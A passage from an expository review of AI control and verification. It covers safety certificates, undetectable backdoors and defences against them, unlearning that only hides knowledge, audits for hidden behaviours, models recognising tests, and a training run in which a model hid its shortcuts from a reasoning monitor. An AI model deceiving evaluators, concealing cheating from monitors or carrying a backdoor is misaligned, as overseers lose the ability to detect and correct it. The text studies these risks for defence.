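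If a catastrophe must not happen even once, checking for it by sampling takes more runs of the model than actual use does. Cheng and colleagues set p to 0.05 in their experiments, so their certificates don't cover outcomes with a probability below 5 percent.

The failure rate also depends on how the operator drew the inputs. Cheng and colleagues state that a guarantee holds only for the chosen input distribution, measurement and distribution of opening prompts. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, recommend such certificates to regulators because they hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". That is misleading, even though Amo Alonso also worked on GenCtrl. The formula for m is the same for every distribution, but the certificate covers only the distribution the operator sampled. Data informativity extends a measurement to untested states by assuming linearity,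 and extending this certificate to future conversations similarly requires assuming that they resemble the sampled ones.

Measurement errors also affect the bound. If a classifier detects only half of all harmful replies, 368 conversations without a warning bound the rate of harmful replies at about 2 percent, not 1 percent. If the classifier never detects a certain kind of harm, no number of conversations can bound the rate of that harm.

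Methods that certify one turn at a time give weak guarantees for long conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that all 100 turns of a conversation are safe is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by using regularities in how conversations move between topics and how safety margins change. GenCtrl avoids the problem by sampling whole conversations, but a certificate based on five-turn conversations does not cover a sixth turn.

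### Proving that a failure is possible

An operator who also sees the probability of each token can compute a better lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply than sampling gives. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute such limits for one fixed prompt in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Sampling usually gives a lower limit of zero, because a well-trained model produces no harmful replies in the sample.

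Their method searches the tree of possible replies, in which each branch is a token with a known probability. Suppose a reply is already harmful after its first three tokens, which have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The model then gives a harmful reply with a probability of at least 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 100,000. Finding this one path is enough to establish the lower bound, whereas an operator who relied on sampling would need about 100,000 replies to expect a single example of it. Each further harmful path raises the bound.

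To find such paths, Nazeri and colleagues shift the model's activations along the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless replies. This is the usual way to build a steering vector, and the vector may not represent harmfulness at all. The lower limit is still correct, because the vector only guides the search, while the probabilities come from the unsteered model. Operators can therefore get a sound guarantee without knowing what the vector represents. But a lower limit can only prove that a model is unsafe. If the search finds nothing, the true probability may be zero or the search may have missed the harmful paths.

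### How controllable the tested models were

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a classifier. If a story missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the target score, the story's actual score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Each dialogue lasted up to five turns.

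Without examples in the first prompt, none of the models was fully controllable. Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the range after five turns. With five examples, the controllable sets of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B's still did not.

Feedback often failed to bring the score to its target. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B's target was 96.31 percent, and its first story scored 99.72. The model was then told three times that the text was too formal, but its next scores were 99.64, 99.62 and 99.64. It had only replaced "at once" with "immediately" and then "without delay", and after the next correction it went back to "at once". In another dialogue, one correction raised the score from 12.27 to 25.24, close to the target of 25.65. Scores also often overshot their targets, most visibly when the first prompt contained examples.

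Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, covered more of the range. But without examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. A model that ignored every request and always wrote with a formality of 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average, and random scores would miss by 0.33.

Success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. The table shows how much of the range each model's controllable set covered with five examples:

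| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Part | All | All |
| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Writing an even or an odd number | Not all | All | Not all |

When asked for longer words, Qwen3-4B tended to produce stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. Its formality results gave no reason to expect this. The toolkit can detect such a failure but cannot explain it, a limit that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

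They also tested models that generate images. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. The models were even worse at placing an object in a given part of the image, and tended to put it in the centre.

Colour saturation shows a weakness in the definition of controllability. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. An appendix to the paper calls both models "theoretically controllable" on this task because each value could be produced by some request, while the main text says that saturation is not controllable. A model that chose the saturation at random would also pass the formal test. Operators therefore need to check how closely the results match the requests, as well as the range they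 cover.

All these language models are much smaller than current frontier models. In its discussion of controllability, *Controllable AI* repeats the Gemma3-4B result and adds no larger model. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what today's best models can do, although the theorems apply to those models unchanged.

### Reaching an output and excluding one

One successful test proves that some input gets a model to write a story with a formality of 0.7, and an operator who wants such a story needs only one. But failed attempts to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent don't prove that it never will, unless they cover every input that anyone might send.

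The controllable set can even leave out unsafe replies that the system can produce. Suppose there are three opening prompts, two that can lead only to safe replies and a third that can lead to safe or unsafe ones. The controllable set contains only "safe", because only safe replies are reachable from all three. To assess safety, the operator should look at the union of the reachable sets, which also contains "unsafe".

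It also matters who chooses the inputs. A model that its users can steer to any output is fully controllable and, for that reason, unsafe. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) used an early theory of controllability for chatbots to argue that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meaningful sentences, so a skilled adversary could steer it anywhere in that space. They proposed that designers add safeguards to keep the chatbot away from forbidden regions, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles.

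The theory by Soatto and colleagues assumes far more than GenCtrl does. It guarantees controllability if, with the rest of the context fixed, changing one earlier token always changes the next token, and every next token can be produced this way. Real models surely violate this condition, since "big" and "large" often lead to the same next word. Soatto and colleagues also assume a similar one-to-one relation between meanings, and they note that exhaustively testing a related property would be impossible in practice.

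*What's the Magic Word?* proves the kind of theorem needed for safety, one that rules out an output for every permitted input. The theorem applies to an attention layer, the part of a network that moves information between tokens. Some of the layer's output comes from fixed text that the user cannot change, and the theorem uses the component of this output at right angles to the target. If that component is longer than k·γ for any fixed token, where γ is a number calculated using the layer's weights, no k added tokens can make the layer produce the target. For example, if the length is 5 and γ is 2, two added tokens cannot be enough, but three might be. An operator therefore needs access to the weights, and the theorem covers only one layer of a network that may have dozens.

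Experiments in the same paper show that an output's ordinary probability is a poor guide to whether someone can force it. The researchers searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely next one. For Falcon-7b, they succeeded with about 46 percent of targets drawn evenly from the most to the least likely tokens. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after at most four tokens were added. The other 54 percent of targets may also be reachable, since the search could have missed prompts that work.

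*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. If the two are different enough and the ill-behaved component has any weight, some prompt will make it dominate. Suppose its weight is one in a million, and each sentence in a prompt is ten times as likely under it as under the well-behaved component. After six sentences the two components are about equally likely, and after eight the ill-behaved one has a probability of about 99 percent.

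Now suppose that further training cuts the initial weight to one in a billion. An attacker then needs only three more sentences to cause the failure, while a tester who samples ordinary conversations needs about a thousand times as many conversations to detect it. Making a failure rarer can make it much harder to find without making it much harder to cause. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the ill-behaved component entirely, and real models may not behave like such a mixture. Still, the theorem is a strong reason not to treat a low failure rate as protection against people who are looking for failures, or against a model that hides them on purpose.

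### Guarantees that hold for every input

A program that checks each reply before anyone sees it can exclude an output without sampling or access to the model's weights. If the program releases only whole numbers from 0 to 10 and replaces everything else with 0, no prompt can make the system release any other text. This remains true even if the operator knows nothing about the model or someone secretly replaces it.

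This is the best case for the behavioural view, but the guarantee covers only what the program can check. For example, the program may release a "7" that is the wrong dose of a drug. For open-ended text, the program has to be a classifier or another language model, and the operator then has to ask which inputs make that checker fail.

The evidence again supports the view that how much an operator must know depends on the goal. As the behavioural view holds, inputs and outputs are enough to show that a wanted output is reachable, or that a failure is uncommon in conversations like those sampled. The model-based view is right that samples can't exclude a rare failure or one that an adversary is trying to cause, but the missing knowledge need not concern representations. A strict limit on outputs can be enough for narrow tasks. For open-ended tasks, a bound computed from the weights might be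 enough, if the theorem about one attention layer could be extended to a whole network.

Researchers could measure how much access to a model's weights helps testers limit its possible failure rate. They would build models that fail at known rates, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, and give two groups of testers the same computing budget. One group would have only the interface, and the other would also have the weights. Each group would state the lowest upper limit on the failure rate it could justify, and the researchers would check how often those limits were correct. If the group with the weights reliably justified much lower limits, certification against rare catastrophes should require access to the weights. Otherwise, operators would have to rely on restricting what a model can output or do.

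## Can control work when the dangerous behaviour does not show?

An operator who can't list every bad output has to worry about behaviour that no test brings out. Someone may have planted a fault in the model, or training may have hidden a dangerous ability without erasing it. A model may also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

In the two-state system from the first section, no controller that relied on the sensor could stop the growth of the variable that the sensor did not detect. If unsafe dispositions in a language model are like that variable, no controller that relies on the model's outputs can control them.

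### Growing variables and dormant faults

The best-studied case is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a particular trigger. Unlike the growing variable, a backdoor does not change by itself if the model's weights are fixed. Some input will also reveal a backdoor, whereas no input could make the variable show in the output. An inspector who tried every possible prompt would therefore find the backdoor, but in practice there are far too many prompts to try.

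The impossibility proof for the growing variable therefore doesn't carry over to backdoors. An operator who can't find a backdoor may still be able to keep the trigger from reaching the model, but a variable that grows unaided has no trigger to block. The comparison fits better if an AI keeps learning while in use, or writes notes for itself to use later, because small changes could then build up between inspections.

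### Backdoors that no feasible test finds

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can make a backdoor extremely hard to detect. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. In outline, the model returns whatever the attacker wants if the input carries a valid signature, and its normal answer otherwise. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see the difference. If that meant guessing a 128-bit pattern, trying every possibility at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years.

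Anyone who read the code of such a model could notice the signature check. The second construction, which has no such visible sign, applies to learning algorithms that first draw a set of random functions and then learn how to weight their outputs. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draws. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an inspector with the architecture, weights and training data still can't distinguish the result from an honestly trained model in any feasible time.

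This is a problem for both the model-based view and the behavioural one, since people can know all the equations and still fail to find the fault. But it is a worst case, because it requires an attacker who designs the fault to escape notice. The second construction also covers only a simple family of models, very different from a modern language model. A dangerous disposition that arose by accident in training would have no secret key to protect it, so it may be much easier to find.

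### Removing a fault without finding it

An operator can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that nobody can find, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

In their example, a tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud and is 90 percent accurate on ordinary returns. But the company that built the model designed it so that tiny changes to a return, such as "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street", make the model pass that return. Only the company knows which change works for which return, and it can sell that knowledge to tax evaders.

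The defence is never to ask the model the question that matters. Suppose that the true answer is the linear function f(x) = 7·x, with all arithmetic modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. For any number r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The operator picks r at random from 0 to 99, asks the model for the two values on the right, and subtracts. Suppose the model is correct except at x = 13, where it returns 0 instead of 91. With r = 58, the operator asks for f(71) and f(58). The model correctly returns 97 and 6, and the difference is 91.

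The operator didn't need to know that 13 was the trigger, or even that a trigger existed. Each question taken alone is a uniformly random number whatever x is, so the trigger comes up only by chance. In this example the method fails only when r is 0 or 13, because either value makes f(13) one of the questions. More generally, if the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, each of the two questions has a 1 percent chance of hitting an error, so the answer is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer over five draws of r reduces the risk in the example to less than one in ten thousand.

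The two questions must go to separate copies of the model, or to a model without memory, because a model that received both could do the subtraction itself and recognise the trigger.

Similar identities exist for more complicated functions. For a polynomial of degree two, with arithmetic modulo a large enough prime,

f(x) = 3·f(x + r) − 3·f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

and a model with errors on 1 percent of inputs gives a wrong answer at most 3 percent of the time. By this recipe, a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 questions. At degree 49 the bound reaches 50 percent, and a majority vote no longer guarantees anything. Cleverer recipes tolerate more errors, at the price of still more questions.

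### What the true task must be like

Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about the model except its average accuracy, which an operator can check. No method of this kind can work for every task, and theirs requires the true answers to lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function. A Fourier-heavy function gives a yes-or-no answer that depends largely on a few simple patterns in the input. Examples are short decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs.

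Within these limits, the operator does not need the code or the weights. The guarantee is that the answers will be essentially those a clean model would have given, which can still include mistakes.

Randomising an input by adding r is harder with ordinary numbers than in arithmetic modulo 100. If typical inputs cluster around zero and x is 3, then x + r clusters around 3, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore draw random inputs that are related to one another but that each look typical on their own.

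Open-ended language tasks probably lack the necessary structure. Nobody knows how to write the answer to "Is this contract fair?" as a fixed combination of answers to random questions unrelated to the contract. Arithmetic has this structure, but an operator can do it with a calculator instead of an AI system.

An obvious defence for a language model is to paraphrase a prompt several times and take the most common answer. This resembles randomised smoothing, which queries a model at several points close to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that smoothing fails against backdoors because an attacker who cares about one input can corrupt the answers to everything near it while hardly changing the model's average accuracy. Paraphrasing might well destroy a trigger such as the string "abc123", but a trigger such as "the year is 2028" would survive any faithful paraphrase.

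### Steering against backdoors

Without a guarantee of this kind, researchers have tried to find backdoors or switch them off. Attempts to find them have had mixed results. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, and that triggers leave distinctive patterns in the outputs and attention heads. They used both findings to build a scanner that reconstructs triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model on that benchmark, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself. Flagging may be enough for an operator who can choose another model.

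Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the bad action and looked for what would trigger it. They learned steering vectors that produced the action, without using any prompts that contained the trigger, and compared these vectors with sparse autoencoder features to see what they might mean. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Many unrelated vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a vector that causes the action may have nothing to do with the trigger.

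A more direct approach is to use steering to turn the backdoor off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tests this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers were worried about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face labelled "abliterated", which means that somebody has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Users can't easily tell whether that person changed anything else.

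Researchers took one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply filter it out of the prompts. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model.

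This was only one method for finding a trigger-free direction, tested on fairly small models, so other methods may succeed. The failure is still informative because Anthropic had used these questions for detection. If a trigger causes both a bad action and a side effect in the activations, a probe can detect the side effect, but erasing it won't change the action.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. An operator who relied on them might wrongly conclude that steering was harmless.

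### Knowledge that training hides

Unlearning is training that aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested unlearning methods in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and most of the methods appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the models had to choose among the letters A to D, some scored close to 25 percent, about the same as guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still got the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly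 before unlearning.

The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. With some, text about cybersecurity disrupts the network's internal computation, so the subject acts like a backdoor trigger. With others, including gradient ascent and NPO, the network seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

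In the K-FADE and CUT models, unlearning had worked much like a steering vector written into the weights. It controlled the test score, but anyone with the weights could remove it. Whether this matters depends on whom the operator is worried about. A customer who can only chat with the model may never get at the hidden knowledge, but someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model. According to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models in 2024 on some of the supposedly deleted facts. Accuracy on other deleted facts, which nobody could have inferred from the first ones, recovered to 88 percent of its original level.

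Much of the hidden knowledge did show in the outputs once somebody compared the probabilities of answers, which can be done without looking inside the network. Supporters of the behavioural view can therefore cite part of this result as evidence.

### Neurons as sensors and as steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether individual neurons could serve as ready-made tools for detection and control. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly it fires, so the vector acts as a built-in steering vector. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one neuron fires on questions about both the password cracker John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel. But in both cases its vector pushes the model towards the word "John", so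 the neuron's effect is much easier to describe than the inputs that make it fire.

Steering models with neurons chosen by both their causes and their effects worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The study's audit bears most directly on behaviour that doesn't show. It used 58 fine-tuned models with a hidden behaviour and 10 clean ones for comparison. The auditor was an AI, Claude Opus 5.5, which examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools:

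| The auditor's tools | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One model had learned to talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

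Most of the improvement in the table came from steering the model along directions that nobody had labelled in advance. The auditor watched how the model changed, so unidentified vectors helped expose hidden behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (2025) similarly aims to find, without access to the fine-tuning data, what fine-tuning has added to a model. Both approaches need the original model for comparison, and no clean original exists if a dangerous disposition arises during a model's main training. In the auditing tests, the researchers also knew each model's hidden behaviour and could check the auditor's answers, which nobody could do if the behaviour were unknown.

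### Models that recognise a test

A capable model might acquire a backdoor trigger that nobody planted, by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would cheat on 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 percent of tests. It would then cheat on only 0.5 percent of tests, a twentieth of the true rate. Running more tests helps to detect rare failures, but it wouldn't correct this error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 percent.

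Developers mainly look for signs of such recognition in what a model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at Anthropic, that can find signs of it even when the model writes nothing about it. The tool consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation vector into a short text, and the second turns that text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for making the second vector close to the original. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, so the texts must carry some information about the activations.

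This objective doesn't reward a text for being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries, which keeps the texts readable, but many details are still false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than specifics, especially themes that recur over neighbouring tokens.

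In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. In the run that the researchers describe, its written reasoning showed no suspicion that this was a test, but the texts produced from its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure such awareness more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the text for any of those tokens referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the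 prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These comparisons are good evidence that the tool picks up something related to recognising a test, but they don't make its percentages reliable. On the blackmail test, the tool's percentage was lower than the percentage of transcripts in which the model openly voiced a suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If only one token in a thousand carries a sign of awareness, 50 random tokens will miss it about 95 percent of the time.

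### Steering a model so that it shows its behaviour

Anthropic also used steering to suppress awareness of tests when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Each steering vector was the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. The auditors subtracted the vectors at every layer, at strengths of up to a tenth of the average activation length at the middle layer. In six of nine alignment evaluations, there was almost no awareness to suppress. In the other three, both written and unwritten signs of awareness steadily declined as steering strength increased.

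Such steering is meant to make tests more informative, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing what the vector represents. If the steered model behaves worse, it may have been suppressing that behaviour before, or the vector may have weakened its caution in general. Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much damage any push of that size would do, but it can't rule out that this particular vector also represents something else, such as wariness of strange requests. The fall in unwritten awareness is also weak confirmation, because the auditors had subtracted from the activations much of what the autoencoder would detect.

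Researchers can use autoencoders to make vectors whose intended meaning is known beforehand. In one toy experiment, the user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text the autoencoder produced for a token at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then turned the original and edited texts back into activations and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random vector, although the edit did not specify which number to produce. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

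The same tool, an autoencoder, helped an auditing agent investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in its own grading and to hide that it did so. With the tool, the agent could find the root cause of this behaviour without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the agent's results. When the tool was trained on a later layer, its output mentioned the model's individual habits but not the motive behind them.

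### When a penalty reaches the sensor

All these readings are useful only while they keep their meaning, which they can lose through training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The details are in the safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and was not part of any production model.

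Over the run, words connected with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, open mentions stayed roughly constant.

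Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 percent rise in signs of cheating means it took 1,260 over the same number of tasks at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61 percent drop, even though the model was cheating more.

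Feedback control requires a sensor that measures the right thing. Google's case adds the requirement that the controller must not be able to alter the sensor. An air conditioner that blows cold air onto its thermometer will get a low reading even when the room is hot. Training can have a similar effect on a language model, because the model produces both the shortcut and the sentence that mentions it, and rewording the sentence may be easier than removing the shortcut.

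The comparison run suggests that developers can avoid this by leaving any signal they want to monitor out of the training objective. The same caution applies to probes, neuron readings and autoencoder texts. A steering vector set once can't learn to evade a probe, but if gradient descent chooses the vector by its effect on the probe's score, it may find one that changes the score and little else. Selection can have a similar but weaker effect. A developer who trains ten models and releases the one with the cleanest readings may be choosing the model that best evades them.

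### How much hidden behaviour requires an operator to know

The evidence leans towards the model-based view, at least for open-ended tasks. The steering direction that *Ghost Hunt* built without the trigger did nothing useful, and auditors found far more hidden behaviour once they could look inside the models. They were helped by partial knowledge, such as which neurons fine-tuning had changed, some of which came from pushing on directions that nobody had identified. Removal without detection is an exception, because it requires no knowledge of the model's internals, though the operator must know a great deal about the structure of the task.

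A blind contest could test how far this conclusion holds. One team would give a set of models hidden dispositions, some planted through a trigger and others left to emerge from flawed rewards, and would include some clean models. A second team would try to make every model safe with steering, paraphrasing and further training, without first looking for the dispositions. A third team, with the same computing budget, would first try to find each disposition with interpretability tools. The first team would then try to set off the dispositions, count how many had survived, and measure how much each treatment had damaged the models' other abilities. If the second team did about as well as the third, operators could often skip the search. If it did much worse, steering with vectors of unknown meaning would be a poor defence against behaviour that doesn't show.

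## Does steering keep working when the inputs, the task or the model change?

Test results can mislead even without deception by the model, because conditions change. Users send prompts unlike those in the test, operators begin to care about other behaviours, developers replace one model with another, and some models may keep learning while in use. Any of these changes may make a previously effective steering vector work badly.

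### Prompts that steering pushes the wrong way

Early work on steering mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two models with difference-of-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's scores for two answers, only one of which showed the wanted behaviour. In several sets, the vector shifted this gap in favour of the other answer on almost half of the questions.

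Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 such sets with Llama2-7B. Steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, with shares from 3 to 50 percent in individual sets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would move about half of the questions the wrong way, so 50 percent may only mean that the vector is useless. But in some sets Tan and colleagues found two distinct clusters of questions, and the vector clearly pushed one of them in the wrong direction.

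An average can hide such reversals. Suppose a vector raises the gap by 2 on two questions and lowers it by 1 on a third, for an average change of +1. Doubling the strength raises the average to +2, so an operator who tunes by the average will choose the higher strength, even though it also doubles the drop on the third question. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports steady steering effects in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it evaluates steering by average changes, which cannot rule out reversals.

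Some of the variation comes from irrelevant details. Tan and colleagues balanced the data by randomising whether the wanted answer was A or B, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. The models were still easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors made without these instructions usually still worked on prompts that included them, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for operators, who mostly want to steer models towards things the models would not otherwise do.

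### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations. A difference-of-means vector averages the activation differences within many pairs of examples. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when these differences pointed in similar directions. When they were scattered, the average represented most of them poorly. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), suggests that adding one vector is too simple to approximate how a network represents many behaviours. That may be right, but the experiments show only a correlation between scatter and unreliability.

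Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted answers, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within each group. If the averages are 3 apart and the variances are 4 and 5, the ratio is 3²/(4 + 5), or 1. If the variances are ten times as large, the ratio falls to 0.1. The correlation between this ratio and the average steering effect was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation in the effect.

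Computing the ratio requires access to activations, but not knowledge of what the steering vector μ represents. In a simulation where the researchers chose the true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well μ matched it. This suggests that steering works better when the vector is close to the right direction. Nobody could check this in real models, where some third factor may produce both the separation and the steering effect.

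These studies used multiple-choice answers, but Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million written replies from three small models in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. Weak steering usually left the concept out, and strong steering ruined the answer. Averaged over all strengths, 11 to 23 percent of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts, so a single strength suits few cases.

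Fan and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether steering would succeed, using the activations at the first few tokens of a reply. The program compares steered with unsteered activations over several layers, and most of its predictive power came from the first two tokens. They used it to choose which steering strengths to try on each prompt. This search achieved 98 percent of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11 percent as much text.

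When inputs change, using information from inside the network has therefore reduced the number of tests needed, but it has not produced better results than exhaustive testing. The reduction matters because nobody can try every steering strength on every prompt. But the program learned from labelled replies, and the search still had to generate complete replies and have a judge check them. Neither the program nor the search required anyone to identify a representation.

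### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering for one behaviour usually changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours, such as taking initiative and being thorough. They made a steering vector for each behaviour and tested the vectors on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, about 50 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. A separate model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

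Each working vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, and the largest was more than one point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the side effects. One pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Many vectors made replies more elaborate or more terse, and other behaviours changed as well.

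*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of steering with 18 existing datasets. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, worsened most, by up to 76 percent. Steering against false or unsupported answers also changed how often models agreed with political statements, by as much as 28 percent towards the left in one case and 25 percent towards the right in another. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percent.

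That last result seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that adding a vector at every token ruined a model's arithmetic. The results may differ because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount, and because their main reasoning tests were multiple choice. Without the limit on prediction changes, steering became more effective for some goals, but side effects often more than doubled. Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen type of prompt. This usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects, but did not eliminate the side effects.

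Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards an unrelated trait can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same for vectors meant to make models more compliant or better at following a format. Some operators check whether a vector is nearly at right angles to the direction associated with refusal, but Ong and colleagues found that this check did not show whether steering was safe. Operators therefore have to repeat their safety tests with the vector in place.

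### Forecasting side effects or measuring them

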